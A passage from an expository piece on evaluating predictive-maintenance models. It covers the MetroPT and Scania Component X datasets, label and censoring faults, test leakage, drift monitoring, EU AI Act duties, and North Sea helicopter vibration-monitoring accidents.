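The compressor on the roof of a Porto metro train feeds several systems, including the suspension that keeps the train level however many passengers are on board. The train has no backup unit, so it has to leave service when the compressor fails. In *The MetroPT dataset for predictive maintenance*, Veloso, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) published data from one of these compressors to help others develop new methods. An earlier version, *A Benchmark dataset for predictive maintenance* (Veloso, Gama and colleagues, 2022), describes the recording in detail.

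Eight analogue sensors measure quantities such as pressure, oil temperature and motor current. Eight digital signals show the state of valves and switches, and a GPS receiver records position and speed. The equipment took a reading every second from January to June 2022 and produced about 10.98 million rows. Six complete months would have produced about 15.6 million, so roughly 30% of the seconds are missing. The train may have been idle at night during those seconds, but a lost connection would leave the same kind of gap.

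The operator's maintenance reports list three failures: an air leak of about four hours, another of half an hour, and an oil leak that lasted nearly three days and badly damaged the compressor. The operator wants at least two hours' warning before a train becomes unusable, so that the train can leave the line safely. The useful measure is therefore recall at two hours' notice, meaning the share of failures the system detects at least two hours before the train becomes unusable.

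Researchers have also released two related datasets:

| Dataset | Period | Signals | Recorded failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetroPT | January to June 2022 | 16, plus GPS | 2 air leaks, 1 oil leak |
| MetroPT2 | 28 April to 28 July 2022 | 16 | 1 air leak, 1 oil leak |
| MetroPT-3 | February to August 2020 | 15 | 4 air leaks |

The best result on MetroPT2 comes from *Interpretable Rules for Online Failure Prediction* (Jakobs, Veloso and Gama, 2025), whose model detected both failures with no false alarms. The model is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses half an hour of readings and then reconstructs them. It is trained only on readings from normal running, so a large reconstruction error means that the readings are unusual. It warned of the air leak 163 minutes before the low-pressure signal in the driver's cab, and of the oil leak more than two days before that signal.

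Jakobs and colleagues then looked for simple rules that would reproduce the model's warnings, and found that one sensor was enough. Whenever the air flow exceeded about 16 cubic metres an hour at any point in a half-hour window, that window belonged to a failure. They conclude that the dataset is less challenging than researchers had thought. Veloso and colleagues had written that fixed thresholds typically fail to detect such failures. Both statements can be true, because the rule came from data that already contained the failures, and nobody has shown that an engineer would have chosen a threshold of 16 in advance.

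The neural network has a similar weakness. Jakobs and colleagues say they found that its threshold and smoothing factor gave a perfect score, but the dataset has no third failure on which to test these settings. Even without this problem, two detections would be weaker evidence than the three tests in the helicopter example, because a model with a recall of 22% would detect both failures about one time in 20.

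The MetroPT data come from a single compressor, so a model cannot learn from them how compressors differ. A flow of 16 cubic metres an hour may indicate a leak on any train in the fleet, or only on this one. The recordings run only from January to June, so they contain no autumn, and the only recorded failures are two air leaks and an oil leak. The failure rate is probably not typical, because researchers had good reason to publish a period in which something broke. At three failures per compressor every six months, even a small fleet would have dozens a year.

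### Scania: 33,641 trucks and an unnamed part

SCANIA Component X has the opposite strengths. *SCANIA Component X dataset* (Kharazian, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) describes data from 33,641 trucks, split at random into 23,550 for training, 5,046 for validation and 5,045 for testing. The training set has 1.12 million readouts, or about 48 per truck. Each readout contains 14 measured variables, eight of them running totals and six histograms. A histogram might show, for example, how far the truck has driven in each of several temperature ranges. Eight more fields describe the truck itself, such as its engine type and wheel configuration.

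The labels come from invoices and work orders. A truck counts as a failure if a workshop replaced Component X or marked it as repaired, which happened to 2,272 trucks in the training set. For the validation and test trucks, Kharazian and colleagues cut off each record at a random readout and assigned the truck to a class according to how soon the failure followed. Class 4 means a failure within 6 time steps, class 0 means a failure after more than 48 or no recorded failure, and classes 1 to 3 cover the range in between. Kharazian and colleagues do not disclose how long a time step is.

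Scania's experts also supplied a table of costs. An unnecessary workshop check costs 7 to 10 units, while a missed or late warning costs 200 to 500. Dimidov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X*, report the lowest total in their comparison of published models. They used only the last readout from each truck and a standard method built on decision trees. Their results for the test trucks, with classes 1 to 4 combined, work out as follows:

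| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 48 steps of failure | 128 | 14 | 142 |
| Sound (class 0) | 3,147 | 1,756 | 4,903 |

The model's recall is 90%, accurate to within about five percentage points given the sample of 142 failing trucks. But it also flagged 64% of the sound trucks, so only 3.9% of its warnings were right, compared with 2.8% if trucks had been picked at random.

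The cost table explains why a model with so many false alarms can come first. Because a missed imminent failure costs 50 times as much as an unnecessary check, it is worth flagging any truck with more than about a 2% chance of failing soon. Two simple policies give a sense of scale:

| Policy for the 5,045 test trucks | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Flag no truck | 56,100 |
| Put every truck in class 4 | 49,671 |
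| Best earlier model | 39,123 |
| Dimidov and colleagues | 37,733 |

The new model costs 24% less than treating every truck as about to fail, a real but modest improvement. Another of the earlier models in the comparison scored exactly 49,671, so it may have put every truck in class 4. The new model's lead over the best earlier model is also small, at 1,390 units, which is less than the cost of missing three class 4 trucks. The ten versions of the winning method that Dimidov and colleagues trained had an average cost of 39,140. They correctly chose the final version on the validation set, without looking at the test results, and so passed over a version that would have scored 36,724 on the test.

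Dimidov and colleagues acknowledge that so many false alarms turn predictive maintenance into something close to preventive maintenance. The model's predictions also do little to help planners judge how urgent a repair is. Of the 82 test trucks in classes 1 to 3, the model put one in the right class and 73 in class 4.

#### A possible shortcut in the records

The way the records end may partly explain the false alarms. The model flagged 64% of sound trucks in the test, but only 16% in its training data. One reason for the gap is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples. The model correctly classified all 262 training trucks in classes 1 to 3, but did far worse on new trucks.

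The model's most influential input, however, was how long the truck had been using Component X. Medium and low values strongly increased the predicted chance of imminent failure, although one would expect a part that wears out to become more likely to fail with use. In the training data, a repaired truck's record ends at the repair, while a sound truck's record continues to the end of its observation period, so a short record is a good sign that the truck needed a repair. In the test data, every record stops at a random point, so many sound trucks also have short records. A model that had learned to associate short records with failure would flag these trucks by mistake. The published figures fit this explanation but do not prove it, because overfitting alone could have caused many of the false alarms.

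### Faults in the records

Most parts in a well-maintained fleet don't fail during the recording period. In Component X, 90% of training trucks have no repair, so their records show only that the parts lasted at least until recording ended. Statisticians call such records censored. Ignoring them makes parts seem less durable than they are. For example, if two parts fail after 100,000 and 200,000 km, and a workshop removes two others, still working, after 150,000 km each, the failed parts lasted 150,000 km on average. If the failure rate is constant, a better estimate of average life is the total distance covered by all four parts divided by the number of failures, or 600,000 km / 2 = 300,000 km.

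Survival models make this correction by treating censored records as minimum lifetimes. *SurvCF(t)* (2026) applies such a model to Component X and to simulated aircraft engines. The simulation runs every engine to failure, so the engine records have to be cut off artificially. The method assumes that parts leave the record for reasons unrelated to their condition. That assumption fails when mechanics remove the parts that look worst, since those parts would soon have failed. The model then overestimates how long parts last, which is more dangerous than underestimating it.

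Component X has the reverse problem too. A part that a mechanic replaced as a precaution counts as a failure, and a worn part that nobody replaced counts as healthy. A model trained on these labels predicts partly when parts fail and partly when mechanics replace them. If Scania changed its replacement policy, the model could become less accurate even if the trucks stayed the same.

Work orders can also be vague or wrong. The UCI Machine Learning Repository page for the *MetroPT-3 Dataset* (2023) lists one air leak as lasting from midnight to 23:59 on 18 April 2020, which suggests that nobody knew when it began. Such a record can't be used to verify a two-hour warning. Another leak occurred on the night of 29 May, but the repair note is dated 30 April, probably in error for 30 May. A program that used the April date would place the repair a month before the leak and might treat the compressor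 as freshly repaired during the weeks when it was deteriorating. The next leak began six days after that one ended. If the two were the same leak, incompletely repaired, the dataset has three independent failures instead of four.

The repository also gives two sampling rates, one reading per second and one every ten seconds. Only the slower rate fits 1.5 million rows over about seven months. Someone who assumed the faster rate would read 1,800 rows as half an hour of running instead of five hours, and would get every warning time wrong by a factor of ten.

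Sensors and software also introduce errors. A software update to a truck's control unit can reset its counters to zero. Kharazian and colleagues corrected most of these resets before releasing the data, but Dimidov and colleagues still found brief dips and permanent downward steps. They repaired the steps by adding the lost amount back to all later readings. This works because the totals should never fall, but it can't detect errors that push a reading upwards, because those look like ordinary use. The correction would also be harmful in a dataset where a counter is meant to reset when a workshop fits a new part, because the new part would be recorded with the old part's wear.

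When a maintenance log may be incomplete, an engineer can search the sensor signals for unrecorded repairs. *MEDEP*, a method from outside transport, looks for abrupt changes that suggest a maintenance event. Its developers tested it partly on a public dataset with complete maintenance logs, so they could check its findings. A sudden improvement could also come from a recalibrated sensor, so someone still has to ask the workshop what happened.

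### How a test can flatter a model

Researchers usually cut long recordings into short overlapping windows and treat each window as one example. Jakobs and colleagues use windows of 30 minutes that start every five minutes, so each shares 25 minutes of readings with the next. They trained on data from before 1 June and tested on later data. Randomly assigning 80% of the windows to training and 20% to testing would have left nearly every test window with a close copy in the training data.

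Random assignment is equally misleading in a fleet. Suppose 100 trucks provide 40 windows each, 10 of the trucks eventually fail, and a model has learned only to recognise individual trucks from their engine type and running totals. The score then depends entirely on how the researcher divides the data:

| How the data are divided | What the model has seen | Recall on the test |
|---|---|---|
| By window, at random | Other windows from every truck, with the outcome | Close to 100% |
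| By truck | No windows from the test trucks | 10%, if it flags one truck in ten by chance |

In either case, the model has learned nothing about wear and would be useless on a new truck. Kharazian and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping all the data from each truck in the same set.

Splitting the data by truck still doesn't show that a model will work next year, because the test trucks ran in the same period as the training trucks. A realistic test uses later data from other vehicles, which neither public dataset allows. MetroPT has dates but covers only one compressor. Component X covers thousands of trucks, but Scania provided only relative times to protect confidential information. Scania may also have altered the repair frequencies for the same reason, so the dataset can't give a true failure rate.

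The choice of test days also affects what a model's score measures. *An explainable machine learning framework for railway predictive maintenance* (2025) keeps only the MetroPT readings from the day before each failure to the day after, which is at most about two weeks of the six months. This makes the rare failures easier to learn, but it removes most of the ordinary days on which the model could have raised a false alarm, so the score does not measure how often staff would receive one.

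Averages can hide poor results on individual machines. *Revisiting OmniAnomaly for Anomaly Detection* (2026) retested a well-known anomaly detector on computer servers and found near-perfect scores on some machines and very low scores on others. Results could also vary between trains, and a good fleet average would not protect passengers on a poorly monitored one. Suppliers should therefore report results for each vehicle, or at least for each type and route.

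### Two kinds of drift

A model that passes a fair test can still become less accurate in service. Let *x* be the sensor readings and let *y* indicate whether the part is faulty. Input drift is a change in *P*(*x*), the distribution of the readings. Concept drift is a change in *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability of a fault given the readings.

Input drift is common. A cold winter changes the oil temperature, and a hillier route makes an engine work harder. Such changes may make a model unreliable, but only if its training data did not include similar conditions. The UCI Machine Learning Repository suggests training on the first month of MetroPT-3 and testing on the rest, a split that probably contains input drift. The first month was February 2020, and Portugal went into its first pandemic lockdown in March, so a model trained this way learns from full trains and is then tested on much emptier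 ones.

Concept drift is harder to notice because the readings may look much as they did before. Suppose a new supplier's seals begin to fail with only a small leak, so that a flow of 15 cubic metres an hour, once normal, now indicates a fault. The threshold of 16 would miss these failures. Recalibrating or replacing a sensor can have the same effect. If a new flowmeter reads 5% too low, a leak that used to show as 16.5 shows as 15.7, just below the threshold. Drift affects fixed thresholds as much as it affects learned models.

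The share of faulty parts can also change by itself. In the earlier bearing example, 0.94% of alerts were real. If better lubrication halved the number of faulty bearings, that figure would fall to about 0.47%, even if recall and the false-alarm rate among sound bearings stayed the same. Staff might wrongly conclude that the model had deteriorated.

Laboratory studies test models on milder changes than vehicles experience. *Noise-Resilient Whitened Domain Adaptation for Intelligent Mechanical Fault Diagnosis*, published in 2026, uses three test-rig datasets. In one, engineers cut artificial defects into bearings and ran the motor under four loads, at speeds that varied by less than 4%, from 1,730 to 1,797 revolutions per minute (rpm). The metro motors in *DG-FuseNet*, another 2026 study, have a rated speed of 1,800 rpm and a maximum of 4,350 rpm, and they stop at every station.

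*DG-FuseNet* is closer to real conditions because it uses vibration and temperature records of real faults from trains in regular service. Its developers first removed abnormal and invalid records, which is reasonable for comparing diagnostic methods. But a model on a working train also receives the invalid records, and someone has to decide how it should handle them.

None of the five transport studies from 2025 and 2026 described here provides field results on drift. Jakobs and colleagues, Dimidov and colleagues, *SurvCF(t)*, *An explainable machine learning framework for railway predictive maintenance* and *DG-FuseNet* all test their models on recorded data. Such tests can show that a model copes with a change that has already happened, but not how its recall develops over several years in a fleet whose operator changes the records by acting on the warnings. Dimidov and colleagues say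 that their model would need periodic retraining as the fleet and its use change, but they have no later data to measure how quickly it would deteriorate.

### Monitoring a model in service

An operator can check the sensors within minutes, because engineers know how the readings should relate to each other. In the Porto trains, the pressure in the air tanks should be close to the pressure at the pneumatic panel. The motor should draw about 0 amperes when off, 4 when idling and 7 under load. A separate switch turns on when the pressure falls below 7 bar. If that switch is on while the tank sensor reads 9 bar, at least one of them is wrong, and staff should not rely on the model's output until they know which. The same caution applies when a reading is missing or frozen. Filling the gap with a typical value is the worst response, because it makes the compressor appear healthy while it is not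 being measured.

#### Comparing distributions

Slower changes show up when the operator compares recent readings with a reference period. Suppose a truck fleet takes on more northern routes, and its distance driven by outside temperature changes like this:

| Outside temperature | Reference period | Recent period |
|---|---|---|
| Below −20°C | 2% | 10% |
| −20°C to 0°C | 18% | 40% |
| 0°C to 20°C | 60% | 45% |
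| Above 20°C | 20% | 5% |

The population stability index, a common measure of drift, multiplies each row's change in share by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, then adds up the results. Here the index is 0.56, and a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.25 as a large change.

The index shows that conditions have changed, but not whether recall has fallen. The operator should compare January's readings with those from an earlier January, or the check will report drift every winter. For running totals such as those in Component X, the comparison should use the increase since the last readout, because the totals grow even if nothing about the trucks changes.

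#### Control charts on residuals

A residual is the difference between a measured value and the value that a model predicts for a healthy machine. A control chart tracks the residual over time and triggers a warning when it goes outside set limits. Suppose a model predicts the oil temperature of Porto's compressors, and the fleet's daily average residual normally varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2°C. If the chart tests each day separately, with limits at three standard deviations, it triggers a warning only when the residual is more than 6°C from zero, so a lasting shift of 2°C would seldom be detected.

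A smoothed chart is more sensitive. Each day it moves a fraction *α* of the way from its old value *z* to the new residual *r*:

new *z* = old *z* + *α*(*r* − old *z*)

With *α* = 0.15 and independent daily values, the three-standard-deviation limit for *z* is about 1.7°C, and a lasting shift of 2°C pushes *z* past it in about 12 days. Jakobs and colleagues use the same formula and *α* to suppress brief anomalies in their failure warnings. From a normal state, their model raises an alarm after five anomalous windows in a row, which takes 20 minutes from the first to the fifth. This delay is acceptable when the target is two hours' notice.

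Comparing vehicles helps to separate drift from faults. If the residual rises on one train, its compressor may be failing. If it rises on every train in the same week, the cause is more likely to be the weather, a software update or a new type of oil. MetroPT covers only one compressor, so it doesn't allow this comparison, which is another reason why a good result on it is weak evidence that a method will work across a fleet.

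#### Workshop findings and fallback inspections

None of these checks measures recall. To measure it, the operator has to compare the model's past output with workshop findings, which arrive weeks or months later. Workshops need to record the condition of each removed part in enough detail to tell a real fault from a precautionary replacement. They should also open some parts that the model did not flag. In the Component X test, 14 of the 1,770 unflagged trucks were near failure, or about 1 in 126, so a few hundred extra inspections would probably find several missed faults. This would not work for the bearings in the earlier example, where only 1 in 198,000 unflagged parts has a missed fault.

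Because this evidence comes slowly, the operator needs a fallback inspection rule that does not depend on it. For a compressor, the rule might require a manual check after 24 hours without valid sensor data, and a return to the old inspection interval if a control chart stays outside its limits for a week. The operator should set these limits before the model goes into service, while nobody has a reason to explain away a bad reading.

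#### Revalidation after retraining

The usual remedy for drift is retraining on recent data, and the new version needs its own test. As with helicopter monitors, the supplier can replay recordings of past failures, provided those failures were not in the new version's training data. MetroPT has only three failures, so each one set aside for testing removes a third of the training examples, whereas the supplier can easily set aside several hundred of the 2,272 repairs in the Component X training set.

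Retraining can also reinforce earlier mistakes. If workshops open only the parts that the model flags, a faulty part that it misses is labelled healthy in the next training set unless the fault causes a breakdown. The retrained model then learns to treat similar readings as normal. Inspecting some unflagged parts helps here too, because it correctly labels a few of these faults.

### How many failures it takes to notice a decline

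Suppose a model had 90% recall when it entered service, and the operator wants to know whether recall has fallen to 70%. The operator counts the real faults and how many of them the model missed. A few misses are to be expected even at 90%, so the operator concludes that recall has fallen only if the number of misses would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring at 90%. For a fleet with ten failures a year, the binomial distribution gives these figures:

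| Failures observed | Time needed | Misses needed to conclude that recall has fallen | Chance of noticing a fall to 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 year | 4 | 35% |
| 15 | 1.5 years | 5 | 48% |
| 20 | 2 years | 5 | 76% |
| 25 | 2.5 years | 6 | 81% |

A common target is an 80% chance of noticing the decline, which takes 25 failures. A widely used approximation based on the normal distribution gives 20, but the exact calculation shows that 20 failures give slightly less than an 80% chance. Detecting a smaller decline, from 90% to 80%, takes roughly 70 failures, or seven years for this fleet.

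The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the operator learns of every real fault, that the faults are independent, and that recall fell before the counting began. Over the 2.5 years, a model with 70% recall would miss seven or eight of the 25 faults, compared with two or three at 90% recall.

Frequent retraining makes the problem worse. If the supplier releases a new version every year, a fleet with ten failures a year never records 25 failures for any one version. Running the old and new versions side by side on the same failures helps, because engineers can then examine the cases where the two disagree.

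An operator can detect a decline sooner by accepting more unnecessary investigations. If it investigates after three misses in ten failures, the chance of an unnecessary investigation rises to 7%, but the chance of noticing a fall in the detection rate to 70% within a year rises from 35% to 62%. This is sensible for a safety-relevant part, since an unnecessary investigation takes some engineering time and an unnoticed decline could cause an accident. Pooling findings helps even more, because ten similar fleets would together have 100 failures a year and reach 25 in three months. The supplier is best placed to arrange this because it often serves several operators, although a pooled figure can hide a problem that affects only one of them.

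### What the AI Act requires

Articles 10, 15 and 72 of the AI Act address these problems for high-risk systems. They apply directly to the earlier cable-car and road-tunnel examples, but not to a model for Porto's trains or Scania's trucks, because Article 2(2) leaves such models to sector law. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the amended text.

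Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must also take account of the setting in which the system will operate. A provider that trained a compressor model on a single train over one winter and spring would struggle to show that its data represent a whole fleet all year round. The provider must state its assumptions about what the data measure and identify gaps that prevent compliance. For Component X, it would need to explain that the label means "replaced or marked as repaired", which is not always the same as "failed". The provider must also look for biases that could affect health and safety, especially where the system's outputs influence its future inputs, as happens when workshops open only the parts it flags.

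Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and the provider must declare the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. It sets no minimum recall and doesn't require the provider to state how many failures a recall figure is based on, so a provider could declare 100% recall after detecting two failures out of two. A buyer should ask for the number of failures and the warning time. The article also requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and it mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. A fallback inspection rule could be part of such a plan.

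Article 72 requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. For a maintenance model, the most important data are the workshop findings, which belong to the operator. Deployers may provide data under the article, but it does not itself compel them to, so the provider should secure access by contract. Article 19 requires providers to keep the system's logs for a period appropriate to its purpose and for at least six months. Six months would be far too short here, because most of the model's earlier outputs would be gone by the time the operator had seen 25 failures.

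The Act is fairly flexible about retraining. A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if it alters the system's purpose, or if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment. A provider can therefore describe its retraining procedure in advance, including the tests that each new version must pass. Article 9 requires testing against metrics and thresholds the provider set beforehand, which makes it harder to lower the standard after a disappointing result.

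The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026. The amended Article 72 replaces this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply. A fleet with ten failures a year would have two or three in those three months, so a provider that waits for the template before collecting workshop findings will have almost no evidence when its duties begin.

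The technical standards are also delayed. The European Parliament and Council acknowledge in recital 2 of the amending regulation that the delays have made compliance more burdensome than expected. The only standard published so far covers quality management, so providers still have no European standard on data quality. Until one appears, each provider has to decide how many failures, vehicles and seasons make a dataset "sufficiently representative", and justify that choice if an authority asks.

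## North Sea helicopters: warnings that were recorded but not acted on

A monitoring system with good data and a sensible limit can still fail to prevent an accident if its warning doesn't reach someone who can keep the vehicle from leaving. Helicopters carrying workers to North Sea oil and gas platforms provide well-documented examples. Since 1999 the UK has required vibration monitoring on transport helicopters with more than nine passenger seats, and after a failure investigators can use the recordings to see what the system measured and when. The accidents below involved fixed limits or simple inspections rather than learned models, but the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) has tested a learned model on the same kind of data.

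### From gearbox vibration to an engineer's screen

A health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) measures vibration with accelerometers mounted on the gearboxes. Many gears and bearings shake the same casing, so the software has to separate their vibrations. For a gear, it uses a timing signal from a shaft to divide the recording into single revolutions, then averages them. A damaged tooth knocks at the same point in every revolution, so its signal remains after averaging. Unrelated vibration shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of revolutions, so averaging 100 of them leaves about a tenth of it. The CAA's *Helicopter Health Monitoring* (1993), a review of the first North Sea trials, describes further processing that removes the gearbox's known vibration pattern and keeps what is abnormal. The software then calculates condition indicators from the result.

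*Report on the accident to Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR* (2018), by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes how this worked on one 19-seat helicopter. The system took short samples instead of measuring continuously. In steady cruise, it recorded the tail-rotor sensor for at least ten seconds, spent about a minute and a half processing the data, and moved on to the other sensors. A full round took about eight minutes, so the system recorded each sensor for only about 2% of the cruise. It saved the results to a memory card, and the only HUMS warning the pilots could get in flight was that the card was nearly full.

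At the main base, a licensed engineer loaded the card into a ground computer and looked for alerts before releasing the helicopter. The operator, CHC Scotia, also sent each day's data to a support team in Norway, which reviewed it the next day, and to the manufacturer. Only the engineer at the base was sure to see the data before the next flight.

### G-WNSR: the evening before the accident

On 27 December 2016 the helicopter G-WNSR made three flights from Aberdeen, and its rotors turned for 10.4 hours. After 6.9 hours, the HUMS recorded the first reading over the limit from the tail-rotor gearbox. The cause was a bearing that connects a non-rotating hydraulic actuator to the spinning tail rotor. Pilots control heading through this connection. More readings over the limit followed in the last hour of the flight home.

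The indicator was the vibration energy between 15 and 20 kHz, divided by the helicopter's own average. A normal reading was about 1 and the limit was 1.75. The highest reading that day was just over 17, nearly ten times the limit.

The AAIB calls the man responsible for the helicopter that night Engineer A. At about 17:00 the police phoned him about an attempted break-in at his garage, and he went home for an hour to meet them. The police described him as upset. When he returned, his supervisor gave him G-WNSR, which needed post-flight maintenance, a 50-hour check and a HUMS review. He did the HUMS review first, as he usually did, in case it affected the rest of the work.

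The main program showed no alerts. Engineer A then opened a separate set of tools, one of which plotted the bearing energy. This tool gave no alerts for exceedances, so the user had to look for points above a red line. The graph scaled itself to show all 82 days since the last gearbox maintenance, and the two largest exceedances fell in the final hour, which took up about half a pixel on a graph 1,000 pixels wide. Engineer A could see only that the red line, normally near the top, had dropped towards the bottom. He had never seen an exceedance before, but he knew from his training that the axes rescaled automatically.

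He asked a colleague, Engineer B, to look. They thought the graph probably indicated an exceedance and tried to zoom in on it. In the main program, dragging a box to the right, either upwards or downwards, zoomed in. In the separate tool, only the downward drag worked, and an upward drag zoomed out or did nothing. The user guide gave the method that worked in both, but neither the guide nor the training mentioned the difference. When no peak appeared, the engineers decided the odd scale could be a software glitch.

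Their reasoning was understandable, because they had expected to see a peak and found none. But they had failed to display the data, so the missing peak did not show that the data were normal. Engineer A still had doubts and meant to tell his supervisor before he released the helicopter. He finished the other work, returned to the computer at about 23:45, and signed the release without remembering the graph.

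### The flight

G-WNSR left Aberdeen at 07:22 the next morning for the Elgin platform. The HUMS took 12 tail-rotor readings on the way, and the last nine were over the limit. When the helicopter lifted off from Elgin with nine passengers, it swung 45° to the right although the commander had pressed the left pedal fully down. He landed and tried again, and the controls responded normally. The pilots found the event very strange but attributed it to the wind, and set off on the five-minute flight to the West Franklin platform.

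The pilots lost control of the tail rotor about four feet above the deck. The helicopter turned through 187°, struck the deck with its left wheels and stopped near the edge. Nobody was hurt. The AAIB concluded that if they had lost control earlier in the flight, the helicopter would most likely have come down uncontrolled in the sea.

The failing bearing had dragged on the actuator's piston and twisted it until it broke. The break disconnected the linkage that feeds back the actuator's position, so the actuator moved the tail-rotor blades unpredictably. The bearing was too badly damaged for investigators to find out why it had failed.

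The support team in Norway found the exceedances in its morning review and called Aberdeen at 13:11, more than four hours after the accident. Between the first exceedance and the accident, the helicopter's rotors had turned for five hours, about four of them in flight.

### Display, procedure, workload and authority

The display was probably the main reason the engineers did not act on the warning. A newer program from Sikorsky opened with a list of every exceedance, so they would not have had to zoom in to see it. Sikorsky had released the program in May 2015, 19 months before the accident, and CHC Scotia was trying it out. But Sikorsky did not issue the supporting maintenance manual changes until March 2017, so the engineers on shift were still using the old program.

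The written procedure was also flawed. The operator's flowchart left out the bearing-energy check, so an engineer who followed it exactly would never have opened the graph. Engineers checked the graph anyway because they were trained to. They were supposed to tell the team in Norway about any alert, but the tool had not raised one. Engineer A could still have called for support, which was available at all hours.

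CHC Scotia later required a second licensed engineer to check the data before release. This could have helped with the forgotten note, because a second person would have asked about the HUMS review just before the release. It might not have prevented the misreading of the graph, since two engineers had already looked at it and reached the same wrong conclusion.

Workload is a weaker explanation, as the AAIB found the hangar calm and well organised and thought fatigue was at most a minor factor. The more likely causes were the absorbing work that came between the graph and the signature, and the break-in, which Engineer A may have started thinking about again as he prepared to go home. Explaining the helicopter's condition to the night shift would probably have reminded him, but he did not have to because no work remained for them. A written note on the release paperwork would have been a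 simple safeguard.

Lack of authority does not explain the release. In the Sandusky derailment, managers overruled a crew that wanted to leave a smoking vehicle behind, but Engineer A released G-WNSR on his own signature, and there is no sign that anyone pressed him to do so. He also had no software recommendation to override. The pilots also had the authority to stop at Elgin, but they did not know about the exceedances.

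### Four hours of warning

CHC Scotia allowed at most five flying hours between downloads. CAA guidance allowed 25, or 10 for parts under close monitoring. Suppose a helicopter always uses the full interval, and a bearing gives its first exceedance at a random moment, four flying hours before it fails:

| Interval between downloads | Chance that a download comes before the failure |
|---|---|
| 25 flying hours | 16% |
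| 10 flying hours | 40% |
| 5 flying hours | 80% |
| 4 flying hours | 100% |

Even CHC Scotia's stricter rule would miss one such failure in five. The download on 27 December came in time, so a shorter interval would have helped only by giving someone a second chance to see the problem. EASA's standard of three reviews within the warning time would require a review every 80 minutes for this bearing, even without a safety margin.

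Sikorsky later replayed the recordings to see whether the warning could have come sooner. Changing the limit made no difference, but new algorithms, applied to indicators that focused on this bearing, extended the warning to just over 16 flying hours, enough for three downloads at five-hour intervals. The result is encouraging but, like the airflow rule for the Porto compressor, it comes from a failure the developers already knew about.

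The tool was also unlikely to detect a fault soon after maintenance, because it needed 200 readings to establish a helicopter's normal level and displayed "Insufficient Data" until then. At one reading every eight minutes, this took about 27 hours of steady cruise, although pilots could speed it up by taking extra readings. In September 2016, a newly made bearing of the same type had failed within two hours of installation. The tool would have had little chance of detecting that failure, because it would not yet have had a limit to compare the readings with.

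### What happened to the recommendations

The AAIB made two recommendations to EASA in 2018. The AAIB's *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR*, a summary updated on 16 January 2026, records the outcome:

| Recommendation | EASA's final response | AAIB's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 2018-006: research ways to take vibration readings more often | Disagreed, December 2025 | Adequate; closed |
| 2018-007: require near real-time analysis and tell the crew of any exceedance, at least before takeoff and after landing | Partly agreed, February 2025; cockpit indications remain optional | Not adequate; closed |

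On the first, EASA answered that modern systems can complete a round of measurements within a few minutes, and that the main obstacle is the need for steady flight. G-WNSR's HUMS took no tail-rotor reading during the swing at Elgin or on the short flight afterwards, because it needed a stable cruise.

The disagreement over the second recommendation is more serious. EASA repeated its doubts about cockpit warnings to land immediately, adding that such a landing could itself endanger the helicopter. The AAIB replied that it had deliberately asked only for a warning on the ground, where the crew can stay put. EASA also reported that its rule-making group, made up of the agency and the manufacturers of large helicopters, considered the requirement unjustified and potentially counterproductive.

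The checks that followed the accident provide some evidence for EASA's caution. By April 2017, operators had inspected this bearing on 253 S-92As and removed 19 of the shafts that contain it, ten of them because the HUMS indicator was above 1.75. Only one of the 19 bearings had unusual wear, so at least nine of the ten removed because of the indicator did not. A cockpit light set to the same limit would mostly have grounded sound helicopters, perhaps on platforms with no engineer to inspect them.

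However, a cockpit warning could use a higher limit than the engineers' graph. G-WNSR's readings reached nearly ten times the limit, and the AAIB counted at least two occasions when the crew, if warned, could have decided not to take off. When a failure develops within hours and far from a maintenance base, the pilots may be the only people who can act in time. The case for warning pilots while they are on the ground is therefore stronger than EASA's answer suggests, provided manufacturers can find a limit that rarely strands a sound helicopter.

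### Three Super Puma gearbox failures

In April 2009 a gear in the main gearbox of G-REDL, an AS332 L2 Super Puma, broke up after a fatigue crack spread through it, and all 16 people on board died. Engineers had found a metal particle on one of the gearbox's magnetic chip detectors 36 flying hours earlier. They discussed it with the manufacturer but did not recognise it as a sign that the gear was breaking up, and the monitoring gave no further indication. They had physical evidence and enough time to open the gearbox, and could have prevented the flight, but without the right diagnosis they had no reason to open it.

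G-REDW, an EC225 Super Puma, ditched in the North Sea in May 2012 after a shaft in its main gearbox cracked. G-CHCN ditched that October after the same kind of shaft failed. Everyone survived both ditchings. According to the AAIB, one vibration indicator could reveal the coming failure 4.62 flying hours ahead on G-REDW and 4.75 on G-CHCN. The operator's review interval was 10 flying hours, so a review would fall within G-REDW's warning time only 46% of the time. A person could have kept the helicopter on the ground only by reviewing the data within those few hours and treating the rise in the indicator as a reason not to fly.

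After these accidents, operators had to review the data at least every four flying hours. The manufacturer then added a cockpit warning for that one indicator, which made the four-hour rule unnecessary. This is a useful precedent for the AAIB's recommendation because it shows that a manufacturer can give pilots a HUMS warning for a specific, well-understood failure, though the same approach may not work for every indicator.

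LN-OJF, another EC225, lost its main rotor near Turøy in Norway in April 2016, and all 13 people on board died. As on G-REDL, a fatigue crack had broken a gear in the main gearbox. The crack grew mostly beneath the surface and released little metal. Neither the chip detectors nor the vibration monitoring gave a usable warning, so the pilots and engineers had nothing to override. Only earlier decisions about the gearbox's design, inspection or replacement could have prevented the failure.

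### G-CIMU: a bearing that nobody was monitoring

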